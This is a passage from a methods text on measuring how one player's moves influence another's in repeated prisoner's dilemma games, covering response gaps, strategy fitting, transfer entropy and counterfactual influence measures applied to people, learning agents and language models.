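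An experimenter can also assign an incentive to an adapting source and let it choose its own strategy. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (Becks and Milinski, 2019), pairs of people played 49 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In one condition, a randomly chosen member of each pair could win a €10 bonus by finishing at least 10% ahead of the other. People cooperated in 35% of rounds in this condition and in 55% when there was no bonus. In the bonus condition, the chosen players cooperated in 31% of rounds and their partners in 38%.

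Becks and Milinski report that players who behaved like extortioners did not become more cooperative when their partners resisted, and that the partners gave in to some extent. The random draw doesn't support this finding directly, because Becks and Milinski identified the extortion-like players partly by those players' results. The partners also knew who could win the bonus, so they may have been responding to that as well as to the other player's moves.

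A programmed opponent may influence an agent differently than an adapting one would. Punishment sometimes changes how a person plays but never changes a program's rule, and an agent may behave differently if it believes that punishment could work. An adapting opponent can also change its approach when its first one fails.

McAvoy and colleagues show how much this can matter in simulations where both players learn. They used a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. Only about 6% of runs ended in mutual cooperation when both players were selfish learners, but most did when one of them was fair-minded. Even when both players began by always defecting, the fair-minded learner started to cooperate occasionally and then found a strategy that made cooperation profitable for the selfish one.

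A researcher can still assign targets at random to a source that learns during a match, provided the source starts every match in the same state. The comparison then measures the influence of the whole learning process rather than that of any single strategy the source uses along the way.

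## How the next move depends on the other player's last move

To study how the target responds from one round to the next, researchers sort its moves by what happened in the previous round. A difference in cooperation rates between two assigned sources does not show these round-to-round responses.

### Four probabilities and the response gap

A round has four possible outcomes, CC, CD, DC and DD, with the target's move written first. CD, for example, means that the target cooperated and the source defected. The researcher calculates the target's probability of cooperating after each outcome, which gives four conditional cooperation probabilities. These define a memory-one strategy, but a researcher can calculate them for any target. If the target remembers more than the last round, each probability is an average over the longer histories that end in that outcome. Santa Barbara (1972) calls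 the four probabilities trustworthiness (after CC), forgiveness (after CD), repentance (after DC) and trust (after DD).

The response gap reduces the four probabilities to one number:

response gap = P(target cooperates | source just cooperated) − P(target cooperates | source just defected)

Tit-for-tat has a gap of 1, and a target that ignores the source has a gap of 0. But a target that responds to the source can also have a gap of 0. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move after scoring 5 or 3 and switches after scoring 1 or 0, so its four probabilities are (1, 0, 0, 1). Against a source that tosses a fair coin, it cooperates half the time after either of the source's moves, although its next move always depends on the source's last one. The researcher can detect this dependence by holding the target's own last move fixed. The gap is then +1 after the target cooperated and −1 after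 it defected. Jung and colleagues' drop after betrayal is a gap of this kind, restricted to rounds that follow the target's own cooperation.

### Rapoport and Chammah's pairs

This way of analysing the game goes back to Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah in 1965. *Attribution of Strategies in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (O'Grady, 1970) describes their experiment, in which 70 pairs of men, 70 pairs of women and 70 mixed pairs played 300 rounds, with several sets of payoffs. The correlation between a player's move and the partner's move in the previous round was 0.51 for pairs of men, 0.34 for pairs of women, and 0.35 and 0.39 in the mixed pairs.

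If both players cooperate equally often, this correlation equals the response gap, so a correlation of 0.51 means a player was 51 percentage points more likely to cooperate after the partner cooperated than after the partner defected. Partners' moves became more alike than expected by chance, but far less alike than those of two perfect imitators.

Rapoport and Chammah used the correlations to explain why men paired with men cooperated much more than women paired with women. They considered two automatic players that choose their first move at random and then copy each other's last move, apart from occasional errors and a slight lean towards higher payoffs. Such a pair tends to settle into mutual cooperation, so Rapoport and Chammah reasoned that men cooperated more because they imitated each other more.

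Rapoport and Chammah also looked at longer sequences, in which one player kept cooperating while the other kept defecting. When the defector was a man, the cooperator stopped cooperating about 2.5 times as often as the defector switched to cooperation. When the defector was a woman, the ratio was 3.7 with a male cooperator and 4.8 with a female one. They pointed out that women might have switched if the cooperators had kept cooperating longer. The ratio therefore depends on the cooperator's patience as well as on the defector's response.

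O'Grady objects that imitation can't explain how people play against programmed opponents. In an unpublished experiment by Chammah, people played against a program that always cooperated. Imitators would all have cooperated too, but only about half of the people did, and the other half exploited the program.

In the experiment by Montero-Porras and colleagues, fixed partners also came to behave alike. People usually cooperated again after both had cooperated and defected again after both had defected.

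### Forgiveness, retaliation and exploitability in language models

Researchers now calculate similar rates for language models, but their definitions sometimes differ. *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering* (Ong, Lye and colleagues, 2025) uses four rates, each measured against a particular kind of program. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* defines forgivingness and retaliation over all of an opponent's defections. The table compares the definitions and gives the score that tit-for-tat would get under each after round 1.

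| Rate | What the target does | Tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| Forgiveness (Santa Barbara) | Cooperates after it cooperated and the source defected | 0 |
| Forgivingness (*Collaboration and Conflict*) | Cooperates after any defection by the source | 0 |
| Forgiveness (Ong and colleagues) | Cooperates after the source defects and then cooperates | 1 |
| Retaliation (both language-model studies) | Defects after the source defects | 1 |
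| Exploitability (Ong and colleagues) | Cooperates with a source that always defects | 0 |
| Troublemaking (Ong and colleagues) | Defects after a source that always cooperates has cooperated | 0 |

Tit-for-tat is either completely forgiving or completely unforgiving, depending on how forgiveness is defined. Forgiveness rates from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies use the same definition.

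Ong and colleagues altered the internal activity of Mistral-Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, to make it express more or less of a personality trait. Increasing agreeableness raised its median exploitability from 0 to 0.44 and its median forgiveness from 0 to 0.75, and lowered its median retaliation from 1 to 0.25. They conclude that agreeableness promotes cooperation but leaves the model open to exploitation.

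Exploitability and retaliation both describe the response to a defection, so they should add up to 1 if that response is the same against every opponent. They add up to 0.69 for the agreeable model, which cooperated after 44% of defections by the constant defector and 75% of defections by programs that moved at random. The model's response probably depended on its own last move, or on earlier rounds, as well as on the defection.

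### Counts and regression

The simplest way to estimate the four probabilities is to count. Suppose that a match has 101 rounds, which gives 100 pairs of consecutive rounds:

| Previous round | Times it occurred | Times the target then cooperated | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 40 | 36 | 0.90 |
| CD | 20 | 8 | 0.40 |
| DC | 10 | 6 | 0.60 |
| DD | 30 | 9 | 0.30 |

The source cooperated in 50 of the 100 previous rounds and defected in the other 50. The target cooperated next after 42 of the source's cooperations (84%) and 17 of its defections (34%), so the response gap is 0.50. When the rounds are split by the target's own last move, the gap is 0.50 after the target cooperated and 0.30 after it defected.

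A regression on both players' last moves gives the same information:

P(target cooperates) = a + b·x + c·y + d·x·y

Here x is 1 if the source cooperated in the previous round and 0 if it defected, and y is the same for the target. The estimates are a = 0.30, b = 0.30, c = 0.10 and d = 0.20, which reproduce the four probabilities exactly. If the researcher leaves out the last term, the source's move has the same effect in the regression whatever the target did, and b becomes 0.43. The advantage of regression over counting is that the researcher can add other variables, such as the round number. Many researchers would use logistic regression, which keeps the predicted probabilities between 0 and 1.

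### Fitting a mixture of known rules

Strategy estimation starts from a list of rules, such as tit-for-tat and always defecting, and asks what share of targets follows each. The usual model assumes that every target follows one rule but departs from it with probability ε in each round. If a target's n moves match rule k in m rounds, the probability of that record under the rule is

L(k) = (1−ε)^m × ε^(n−m)

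For each target, the researcher multiplies each L(k) by the share of targets assumed to follow that rule and adds up the results. A computer then searches for the shares and the value of ε that make the full set of records most probable. The same numbers give the probability that a particular target follows each rule.

The method can distinguish two rules only if the source has made moves for which the rules call for different responses. If the source always cooperates, then tit-for-tat, grim trigger and constant cooperation all produce unbroken cooperation, so no amount of such data can separate them. The method also assigns one of the listed rules to every target, even a target that follows a rule missing from the list.

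Montero-Porras and colleagues grouped people by how often they had experienced each of the four outcomes, then by how often they cooperated after each, rather than using a fixed list of strategies. For each group, they fitted a hidden Markov model, in which a player switches between unobserved states, each with its own probabilities of cooperating. Some of the fitted behaviour resembled constant cooperation, constant defection, tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift. But a player's own moves partly determine the outcomes they experience, so differences between the groups aren't evidence that the experience caused the behaviour.

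Huynh and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise these four strategies and applied them to language models. The training data came from simulated players, some of which made random errors in 5% of rounds. With these errors, the best classifier, a neural network that reads a match one round at a time, was about 94% accurate.

They then used it on ten-round matches between language models, keeping only predictions with a probability above 0.9. Win-stay, lose-shift was the most common label for Llama 3.1 405B (46.5%) and GPT-4o (34.1%). For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most common label was constant cooperation (31.7%), narrowly ahead of win-stay, lose-shift (29.6%). Mistral Large's labels were more evenly spread, from 19.7% for constant defection to 29.9% for tit-for-tat. They conclude that language models have systematic strategies that differ by model and by the language of the prompt.

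The 94% accuracy applies to simulated players that followed one of the four rules. Nobody knows which rule a language model followed, if any, so the accuracy on language models is unknown.

A rule can also have a high probability but fit poorly. Suppose the error rate ε is 5%, the four rules are equally common, and a target's ten moves match tit-for-tat seven times and each of the other rules five times. Tit-for-tat is then 361 times as likely as each alternative, so its probability is 361/364, or about 99%. Yet a real tit-for-tat player with this error rate would make three or more errors in only about 1% of ten-round matches. Huynh and colleagues take a probability above 0.9 to mean that play closely matches one of the standard rules, but the probability can also be that high because the other three fit even worse.

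Short matches often fit several rules equally well, so Huynh and colleagues added every label consistent with a model's moves. The percentages are therefore shares of labels rather than of matches. If a model spent every match in unbroken mutual cooperation, its labels would be split equally among constant cooperation, tit-for-tat, and win-stay, lose-shift, although its play gave no evidence about how it responds to defection.

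### Two kinds of player who ignore their partner

The response gap can be large even when the source has no influence at all. Suppose that half of the targets cooperate 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, whatever the source does. The source plays tit-for-tat. Leaving out the opening, 100 rounds with each kind of target give these expected counts:

| Target | Cooperated after the source cooperated | Cooperated after the source defected | Response gap |
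|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates 90% of the time | 81 of 90 (0.90) | 9 of 10 (0.90) | 0 |
| Cooperates 10% of the time | 1 of 10 (0.10) | 9 of 90 (0.10) | 0 |
| Both together | 82 of 100 (0.82) | 18 of 100 (0.18) | 0.64 |

The pooled gap arises because the source copies the targets. When the source has just cooperated, it is usually playing a target that cooperates 90% of the time, so the target will probably cooperate again. The source's last move predicts the target's next one only because it indicates which kind of target is playing.

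A regression on both players' last moves doesn't solve the problem. In the pooled data, the probabilities of cooperating after CC, CD, DC and DD are 0.89, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.11, which look like those of a single player who reciprocates with some forgiveness. Whichever move the target made last, its probability of cooperating is still 0.39 higher when the other player cooperated than when the other player defected.

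The gap disappears when the researcher calculates it separately for each target and then averages the results, as the table shows. In very short matches the average is slightly below zero, because each cooperative move used as the "before" leaves one fewer to use as the "after". In a regression, giving each target its own baseline level of cooperation has much the same effect as separate analyses. The experimenter can also prevent the problem by using a source that chooses its moves by coin toss, since its moves are then unrelated to the kind of target it meets and both pooled rates would be 0.5.

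The same doubt applies to Rapoport and Chammah's correlations wherever they combine moves from different pairs. If half the pairs always cooperated and half always defected, the correlation across all pairs would be 1, even though no player ever had a change in their partner's behaviour to respond to.

Separate analysis doesn't remove drift, though. Suppose the clock, which always starts to cooperate in round 5, plays a ten-round match with a tit-for-tat source. The clock cooperates after four of the source's five cooperative moves and after two of its four defections. Its cooperation rate is therefore 0.3 higher after cooperation than after defection, even though it ignores the source. This happens because the source copies the clock, so most of the source's cooperative moves come late in the match, when the clock is already cooperating.

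### Reaction and strategy change

Suppose these problems are absent and a target cooperates with probability 0.8 after the source cooperates and 0.2 after the source defects. If the source cooperates 30% of the time in the first half of a match and 70% in the second, the target's cooperation rate rises from 0.38 to 0.62. The source has influenced the target, but the response gap is 0.6 in both halves. A stable gap like this is evidence of reaction, because the target is applying the same rule to different moves.

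A tit-for-tat player adjusts within one round when its opponent changes strategy, so quick adjustment is weak evidence that a target has changed its own strategy. In *Collaboration and Conflict*, the best language model took an average of 3.7 rounds to recover after an opponent switched strategy, compared with 5.4 for ten people. A fixed rule could explain these figures, because they measure how fast cooperation adjusted. The paper is also inconsistent about who cooperated more after the switch. According to the text, people cooperated more than the model, but the reported rates are 62.3% for people and 66.8% for the model.

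To test whether a player's strategy changes during a match, a researcher can divide the match into successive blocks of rounds and estimate the four probabilities in each. Montero-Porras and colleagues repeated their whole analysis for rounds 1–25, 26–50, 51–75 and 76–100, which is how they found that players explored in the first 25 rounds.

Comparing all four probabilities is better than comparing the response gap alone, because the overall gap can change even when none of the probabilities do. The target in the 101-round example had a gap of 0.50 after its own cooperation and 0.30 after its own defection. Against a source that tosses a coin, the target's overall gap would move towards 0.50 if the target happened to cooperate more often.

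Blocks make the estimates much less precise. For the target with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a block with 25 usable rounds gives a standard error of about 0.16 for the gap if the source cooperates half the time. The difference between two blocks has a standard error of about 0.23, so in a single match only a change of roughly 0.44 or more would be distinguishable from chance. Averaging over 50 similar targets reduces the standard error of the difference to about 0.03.

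A change between blocks is evidence that the rule changed, but showing that the source caused the change still requires a comparison with targets randomly assigned to another source.

### Histories that rarely occur

Even without blocks, some of the four outcomes may be rare. In the 101-round example, DC occurred only ten times, so the estimate of 0.60 after DC has a standard error of about 0.15. The 95% interval for the gap after the target's own defection runs from about −0.05 to +0.65, and the 40 occurrences of CC don't narrow it.

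Pairs that settle into mutual cooperation or mutual defection have few rounds in which only one player cooperates. If two tit-for-tat players both start by cooperating, they cooperate in every round. In the experiment with a program that always cooperated, the response gap is undefined for every participant because the program never defected.

Short matches with language models have the same difficulty. Ong and colleagues' measure of forgiveness applies only when the source defects and then cooperates, with at least one round left for the model to respond. Against a coin-tossing program, this happens only twice on average in a ten-round match, so the rate for a single match will often be 0, 0.5 or 1.

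Calculating gaps only for targets that saw both moves from the source can bias the average. It excludes the pairs that settled fastest, and these may be the pairs whose members responded most strongly to each other.

Some researchers would instead add one imaginary cooperation and one imaginary defection to the counts for each outcome. If an outcome occurred twice and the target defected both times afterwards, the estimated chance of cooperation is then 0.25 instead of 0. If an outcome never occurred, the estimate is 0.5, which comes entirely from the imaginary data.

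A programmed source can produce more of the missing histories by occasionally making a random move. This works only for outcomes that the source can bring about, and a target that always cooperates will never produce DC or DD. The random moves can also change the rest of the match. For example, a grim-trigger target stops cooperating after the source's first defection, so the researcher can observe its response to CD only once.

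## Transfer entropy and related measures of dependence

The response gap was zero when a win-stay, lose-shift target faced a coin-tossing source, even though each of the target's moves depended on the source's previous one. Measures from information theory detect such cases because they quantify how much knowing one player's moves reduces uncertainty about the other's, whatever form the dependence takes.

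The unit is the bit. If a player cooperates with probability p, the uncertainty about its move, called entropy, is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p)

This is 1 bit for a fair coin, 0.47 bits if p is 0.9, and zero if the move is certain.

### Mutual information

Mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty about one variable from learning another. For the source's move x and the target's move y in the same round, it is

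I = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

where the sum covers the four possible outcomes. In the 101-round match from the previous section, the outcomes CC, CD, DC and DD made up 40%, 20%, 10% and 30% of the first 100 rounds, which gives 0.12 bits.

Swapping x and y doesn't change the formula. The source's and target's moves therefore give the same amount of information about each other, so the 0.12 bits can't show who influenced whom.

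To address this, one can compare the source's last move with the target's next one, which gives 0.20 bits in the same match. Schreiber argues in *Measuring Information Transfer* that a time lag doesn't separate information that passed between two systems from information they already shared through a common history or input. Here, the source's last move is related to the target's own last move, which also helps to predict the target's next move.

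### Granger tests and transfer entropy

A Granger test compares two regressions, one that predicts the target's next move from the target's own past and another that adds the source's past. If the second predicts significantly better, the source is said to "Granger-cause" the target, though this only means that the source's past improves the prediction. The usual version assumes linear relationships, which *Modes of information flow in collective cohesion* (Sattari, Basak and colleagues, 2021) gives as a reason for preferring information measures.

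Schreiber's transfer entropy makes the same comparison without assuming linearity. With one round of memory, it is

TE = Σ p(y′, y, x) log₂ [ p(y′ | y, x) / p(y′ | y) ]

where y′ is the target's next move, y its last move and x the source's last move. The sum covers all eight combinations. An equivalent calculation takes the uncertainty about the next move given the target's last move, and subtracts the uncertainty given both players' last moves. In the 101-round match, that is 0.88 − 0.74, or 0.14 bits. The other 0.06 of the 0.20 bits disappears because the target's own last move already supplied it.

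For two possible moves and one round of memory, a Granger test by logistic regression gives the same answer if the regression includes the product of the two players' last moves. Its test statistic is 2n ln 2 times the transfer entropy, where n is the number of pairs of rounds. In the example, the statistic is 19.5, with a p-value of about 0.00006.

*Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026) extends transfer entropy to conversation. It uses a language model to calculate how probable a person's next message is, with and without the other person's earlier messages, and defines semantic transfer entropy as the difference in log-probability, in bits.

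### Four pairs of players

The table shows how much information each player's last move alone provides about the target's next move, alongside the transfer entropy from source to target. All values are in bits.

| Pair | Source's last move | Target's last move | Transfer entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target copies a coin-tossing source 90% of the time | 0.53 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Two tit-for-tat players, both cooperating | 0 | 0 | 0 |
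| Tit-for-tat against suspicious tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift against a coin-tossing source | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If a source chooses each move by a fair coin toss and a target copies the source's last move 90% of the time, the target's next move has 1 bit of uncertainty when the source's last move is unknown and 0.47 bits when it is known. The transfer entropy from source to target is therefore 0.53 bits. From target to source it is zero, because nothing predicts the source's coin tosses. A target that does the opposite of the source's last move 90% of the time also gives 0.53 bits, so transfer entropy doesn't show whether the source encourages or discourages cooperation.

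Two tit-for-tat players that both open by cooperating would each retaliate in the round after a defection, but neither ever defects. Each player's moves are therefore fully predictable without the other's, and the transfer entropy is zero. If one of them opens with a defection, the two take turns defecting for the rest of the match. The transfer entropy is still zero, because each player's own last move perfectly predicts its next one.

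Schreiber found the same combination of 1 bit of lagged mutual information and zero transfer entropy in simulated systems that had settled into a two-step cycle. He considers zero correct because the systems were producing no new information to exchange. But zero is wrong as a measure of influence between the tit-for-tat players, because after round 1 each player's move depends entirely on the other's previous move.

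Zeros of this kind are common when players are very consistent. In the experiments in *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Papadopoulos and Psannis, 2026), 14 of the 20 directed pairs in each game included a player that always cooperated or always defected. Those pairs scored zero automatically, so Papadopoulos and Psannis don't count them as evidence that the test correctly detects an absence of influence. The same caution applies to language models that cooperate in every round.

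### Does information flow from the source?

The win-stay, lose-shift target cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise, so against a source that tosses a coin, the target's next move can be predicted only from both players' last moves together.

James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2016) use essentially this example in *Information Flows?*, with 0 and 1 in place of the moves, to argue that transfer entropy overstates flow. They count information as flowing from a source only if its cause lies solely in the source's past. Transfer entropy assigns the whole bit to the source, but considering the source's past first and then adding the target's past would assign it all to the target. They conclude that the bit belongs to neither player alone.

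The information that the source's and target's pasts give about the target's next move can be split into four parts: what only the source's past provides, what only the target's past provides, what either provides alone (redundant information), and what only the two together provide (synergistic information). Lagged mutual information is the source's unique part plus the redundant part. Transfer entropy leaves out the redundant part but includes the synergistic part, so it can exceed lagged mutual information. *Exploration of synergistic and redundant information sharing* (2014) shows that this happens even in simple linear systems.

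James and colleagues also argue that transfer entropy can understate influence. In their example, two series of coin tosses jointly determine a third by the same kind of rule, and the transfer entropy from each to the third is zero. Taking the other coin into account raises it to 1 bit. Transfer entropy can also miss influence when there are only two players, as with the cooperating tit-for-tat players, but in that case it does so because their moves never vary.

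When transfer entropy is used to measure influence, the criticism that it can be too low is more serious than the criticism that it can be too high. Reversing any of the coin tosses would have reversed the win-stay, lose-shift player's next move, so it is reasonable to say the source influenced that player, even if the effect depended on the player's own last move. A value of zero can't be defended in this way when the target would respond to the source.

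James and colleagues accept transfer entropy as a measure of how much one series reduces uncertainty about another, but they object to calling it a flow. *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* took a similar position eight years earlier, in 2008. It treats transfer entropy as an observed conditional correlation, not a direct effect, and recommends establishing which sources have a causal effect before using it. On that reading, 0.14 bits in the 101-round match means that the source's last move improved a prediction made with one round of memory. The result is useful as long as the researcher states the memory length and the assumption that the players' rules stayed the same.

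### Spiders and saws

An equalizer strategy is a zero-determinant strategy that fixes the opponent's long-run payoff, whatever the opponent does. In *Single Equalizer Strategy with no Information Transfer for Conflict Escalation*, Engel and Feigel (2018) calculated transfer entropy for such strategies directly from their four probabilities and the frequency of each outcome. They studied games such as snowdrift, in which mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players.

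One study found only one equalizer strategy with which two players never both cooperate in the same round. Its probabilities of cooperating after CC, CD, DC and DD (own move first) approach (1, 1, 0, 0). In that limit, each player repeats its own last move whatever the opponent did, so the transfer entropy is zero. The mutual information between their moves is not zero, because when one player cooperates, the other must be defecting.

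Engel and Feigel compared this strategy with fights between male bowl and doily spiders. It predicts that each spider cooperates alone in 17% of fights and that both defect in 66%. The observed figures were 16.5% and 67%. They conclude that the spiders judge their own condition but not their opponent's. However, the zero comes from the strategy they assumed, not from a record of successive moves. They also describe another rule that responds to the opponent and produces the same outcome frequencies.

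Rudolph, Tomforde and Hähner's *On the Detection of Mutual Influences* (2019) uses observed behaviour, relating one system's actions to another's reward with several correlation coefficients and versions of mutual information. It therefore tests for influence on a system's reward, not on its actions. In one simulation, a box moved only if two robots both pushed it. All but one of the measures ranked the real partner above an imaginary robot that had no effect, and did so within 40 steps in each of 100 runs.

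In another simulation, two robots operated a saw that moved only if one pushed while the other pulled. The measures identified the real partner in only 30% to 50% of runs, because the partner's action alone did little to predict whether the saw would move. When Rudolph and colleagues calculated the measures separately for each action of the first robot, detection became almost perfect after about 30 steps. This is the same problem as with win-stay, lose-shift, and holding the target's own action fixed solves it.

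They also tested cameras that learned by trial and error. Detection became less reliable for some measures as the cameras made fewer random moves. In their example, about 66% random moves were enough for precise detection. With less randomness, two systems that happen to repeat their actions in step can appear to influence each other.

### Short matches and long memories

Estimates of transfer entropy are too high on average, because chance differences between the target's observed responses look like information. If the source has no influence, the average estimate is roughly

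m / (2n ln 2)

where n is the number of pairs of rounds and m is the number of extra probabilities needed to include the source's moves. With one round of memory, the researcher estimates four probabilities instead of two, so m is 2. For 50 pairs of rounds, the bias is about 0.03 bits, and one match in 20 would give about 0.09 bits or more by chance.

Longer memory makes the bias much worse:

| Rounds remembered for each player | Possible histories | Bias with 50 pairs of rounds | Bias with 500 |
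|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.03 bits | 0.003 bits |
| 2 | 16 | 0.17 bits | 0.02 bits |
| 3 | 64 | Too few rounds to estimate | 0.08 bits |

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, faced this problem with groups of agents that guessed numbers over a few rounds. Riedl reduced the guesses to two categories, added 0.5 to the count for each combination, and checked the results with the Miller–Madow correction, which adjusts for the expected bias. A researcher can also compare the estimate with estimates from shuffled data, which have a similar bias, if the conditions for a valid permutation test are met.

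Too short a memory causes a different error. Suppose a target ignores the source and repeats its own move from two rounds ago 90% of the time, while the source plays tit-for-tat. The source's last move then copies the target's move from two rounds ago. With one round of memory, the transfer entropy from source to target is 0.53 bits, the same as for the target that did copy its source. Including the target's last two moves reduces it to zero.

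Sattari and colleagues found this error in simulations of moving particles, where a follower adjusted its direction to a leader's and the leader ignored the follower. The transfer entropy from follower to leader was still positive when the leader's direction depended on its own past, because the calculation accounted for only one step of that past and the follower's direction contained information about the leader's earlier movements.

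*Towards a Synergy-based Approach to Measuring Information Modification* says that the target's memory should in general be infinitely long for a proper interpretation. But *Information-theoretic analysis of the directional influence between cellular processes* (2017) points out that the data needed grow so fast with memory that long histories are impractical. A reasonable compromise is to use one round of the source's moves and several of the target's, and to check whether the result holds when another round is added. With three rounds of the target's moves and one of the source's, m is 8 and the bias for 50 pairs of rounds is 0.12 bits.

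### Behaviour that changes during the match

The formula uses one set of probabilities for the whole match. If both players change over time, the source's last move can help predict the target's next one simply because that move indicates how late in the match it is.

Papadopoulos and Psannis measured how often a permutation test finds influence between agents that could not have influenced each other. They used reinforcement-learning agents playing a public goods game and a congestion game over 12,000 rounds. The agents made fewer random moves as training went on. The researchers then paired the moves of agents from separate runs. At the 5% level, the test found influence in 100% of pairs in the public goods game and 99.95% in the congestion game.

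Discarding the first 8,000 rounds, which included the whole decline in random moves, reduced these rates to 3.05% and 11.8%. Shuffling the source's moves only within short blocks of training time worked better overall, giving 5.25% and 5.50%, but it still gave 9.80% in a version of the public goods game with four learners.

Ignoring small values would not have solved the problem, because the false results had a median of 0.012 bits, while some genuine links measured less than 0.008 bits.

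The shortest blocks that Papadopoulos and Psannis tested were about 47 rounds long, longer than most matches with people or language models. With many short matches, a researcher can instead estimate the probabilities for each round across matches, without pooling early and late behaviour.

### Hidden common causes

Two players can also appear to influence each other because something else affects both. Suppose one prompt makes both players cooperate 90% of the time in half the matches, and another makes both cooperate 10% of the time in the other half. Neither player responds to the other. If the researcher combines all the matches, the transfer entropy is still about 0.09 bits in each direction, because the source's last move adds information about which prompt the target received.

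Here the researcher knows the cause and can calculate the transfer entropy separately for each prompt, which gives zero. Schreiber recommends conditioning on known common causes in this way, but a cause may be unknown. In his example, which uses recordings of a sleeping patient, transfer entropy was higher from heart rate to breathing than the other way round, and he notes that both could have been responding to an external trigger.

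Separating matches by prompt doesn't help if both players receive the same new text during a match. If a reminder of the score makes the source defect in the next round and the target defect one round later, the source's defection will predict the target's without causing it.

Sometimes players influence each other through the common input itself. In Papadopoulos and Psannis's study, agents saw only how many players had cooperated in the previous round. In one run, the transfer entropy between two learners was 0.105 bits in one direction and 0.095 bits in the other. Each learner's move affected the count that the other saw, so they could have influenced each other, but both were also reacting to the same count. The researchers acknowledge that these values can't show whether the dependence came from influence or from the shared input.

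Two copies of the same language model have even more in common, since they share default tendencies and may respond in the same way as the record of play grows longer. Conditioning on a few past moves doesn't control for these similarities, and the researcher may not know what else to condition on. The more direct solution is to change the source's move while keeping the model, the prompt and the earlier record the same.

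## Changing one action and comparing what follows

Most programs can play the same round twice from the same state, which a person can't do. The researcher saves everything in the target's memory before round 5, makes two copies of the match, and changes only the source's round 5 move in one of them. Any later difference between the copies is due to that move or to chance.

Comparing the target's move probabilities instead of its actual moves also removes chance from the comparison in the next round. Suppose that, given the history so far, the target will cooperate with probability 0.9 if the source has just cooperated and 0.3 if the source has just defected. If the source cooperates instead of defecting, the target's probability of cooperating rises by 0.6.

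The response gap is a similar subtraction, but it averages over rounds with different histories. This test compares histories that are identical apart from one move. The difference is therefore zero for the clock, which starts to cooperate in round 5 whatever the source does. The test also detects influence that transfer entropy misses, such as that between two tit-for-tat players who cooperate throughout. Changing one player's move to a defection lowers the other's probability of cooperating from 1 to 0.

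### The influence formula

In deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, the method goes back to the influence reward of Jaques and colleagues. They compare the target's probabilities after the source's actual move with an average over all the moves the source could have made:

influence of a = Σ p(b | a, h) ln [ p(b | a, h) / p̄(b | h) ]

p̄(b | h) = Σ q(a′ | h) p(b | a′, h)

In this formula, h is the history, a is the source's actual move and b is the target's next move. The first sum covers the target's possible moves. In the second sum, q(a′ | h) is the probability that the source chooses move a′ given that history, so the average gives more weight to moves the source is more likely to make. If there are several targets, the researcher adds up their values.

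If the source in the example chooses its moves evenly, the target's average probability of cooperating is 0.6. The influence of the two moves is then

- after cooperation: 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.23
- after defection: 0.3 ln(0.3/0.6) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.4) ≈ 0.18

The unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. The formula's average over the source's moves is the mutual information between the source's move and the target's next move.

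Neither number shows whether the source made cooperation more or less likely. The table also includes a target that responds in the opposite direction and a source that usually cooperates.

| Target cooperates after cooperation / defection | Source cooperates | Influence of cooperating | Influence of defecting | Plain difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 / 0.3 | 50% of the time | 0.23 | 0.18 | +0.6 |
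| 0.1 / 0.7 | 50% of the time | 0.23 | 0.18 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 / 0.3 | 90% of the time | 0.02 | 0.72 | +0.6 |

The first two targets have the same divergences, although the source's cooperation makes one more likely to cooperate and the other less likely. The first and third rows have the same target, but the influence of cooperating falls from 0.23 to 0.02 because the source in the third row cooperates so often that the target's response to cooperation is close to its average response. With two possible moves, the plain difference is therefore the better measure of how the target responds. The divergence is more useful when the target has many possible actions and no single difference can summarise the change.

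### A known target and a learned model of it

Jaques and colleagues calculated influence in two ways. In the basic version, the researcher reads the target's probabilities directly from its neural network. The researcher must hold fixed both the target's current observation and its network's memory of earlier steps. Otherwise, a difference in memory could be mistaken for an effect of the source's action.

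The basic version also assumes that the source acts first in each time step and that the target sees that action before responding. Influence within a step can then run in only one direction, so Jaques and colleagues divided the agents into those that could influence and those that could be influenced. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players move at once, so the researcher has to look at the target's move in the next round.

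One agent in their experiments influenced another by revealing information. In a game where agents collect apples and clean a river, it learned to move only when it was going after an apple. When it moved, a nearby agent could infer that there was an apple outside its field of view, and the nearby agent's action probabilities changed.

In the other version, each agent trains a network to predict the other agents' next actions from everyone's previous actions and its own view of the game. The agent then feeds in actions it could have taken instead and compares the predictions. Because the effect appears one step later, any agent can influence any other.

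This version needs stronger assumptions. The source's observations have to be held fixed, so that nothing that made the source act as it did can also explain the target's response. The network must also model how the game changes between steps and what the target remembers, neither of which the source can see directly. Jaques and colleagues expected errors in these predictions, so they rewarded influence only when the target was in the source's view, because the predictions were more accurate then.

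A model can predict well and still be wrong about influence. For example, the earlier pool contains two kinds of target, both of which ignore their tit-for-tat source. A model given only the source's last move would learn the misleading pooled rates, so changing that move in the model's input would change its prediction by 0.64, when the true difference is zero. Giving the model more of the match's history would help, because it could then distinguish the two kinds of target.

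### Whether the source could have made a difference

The formula of Jaques and colleagues can miss the influence of a very consistent source, because it weights each action by the source's probability of taking it. If a tit-for-tat source is certain to cooperate next, defection gets no weight in the average, so the measured influence is zero even if the target would retaliate. *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Du, Ye and colleagues, 2023) draws the replacement actions uniformly instead. With equal weights on cooperation and defection, the measured influence on a tit-for-tat target is 0.69 nats.

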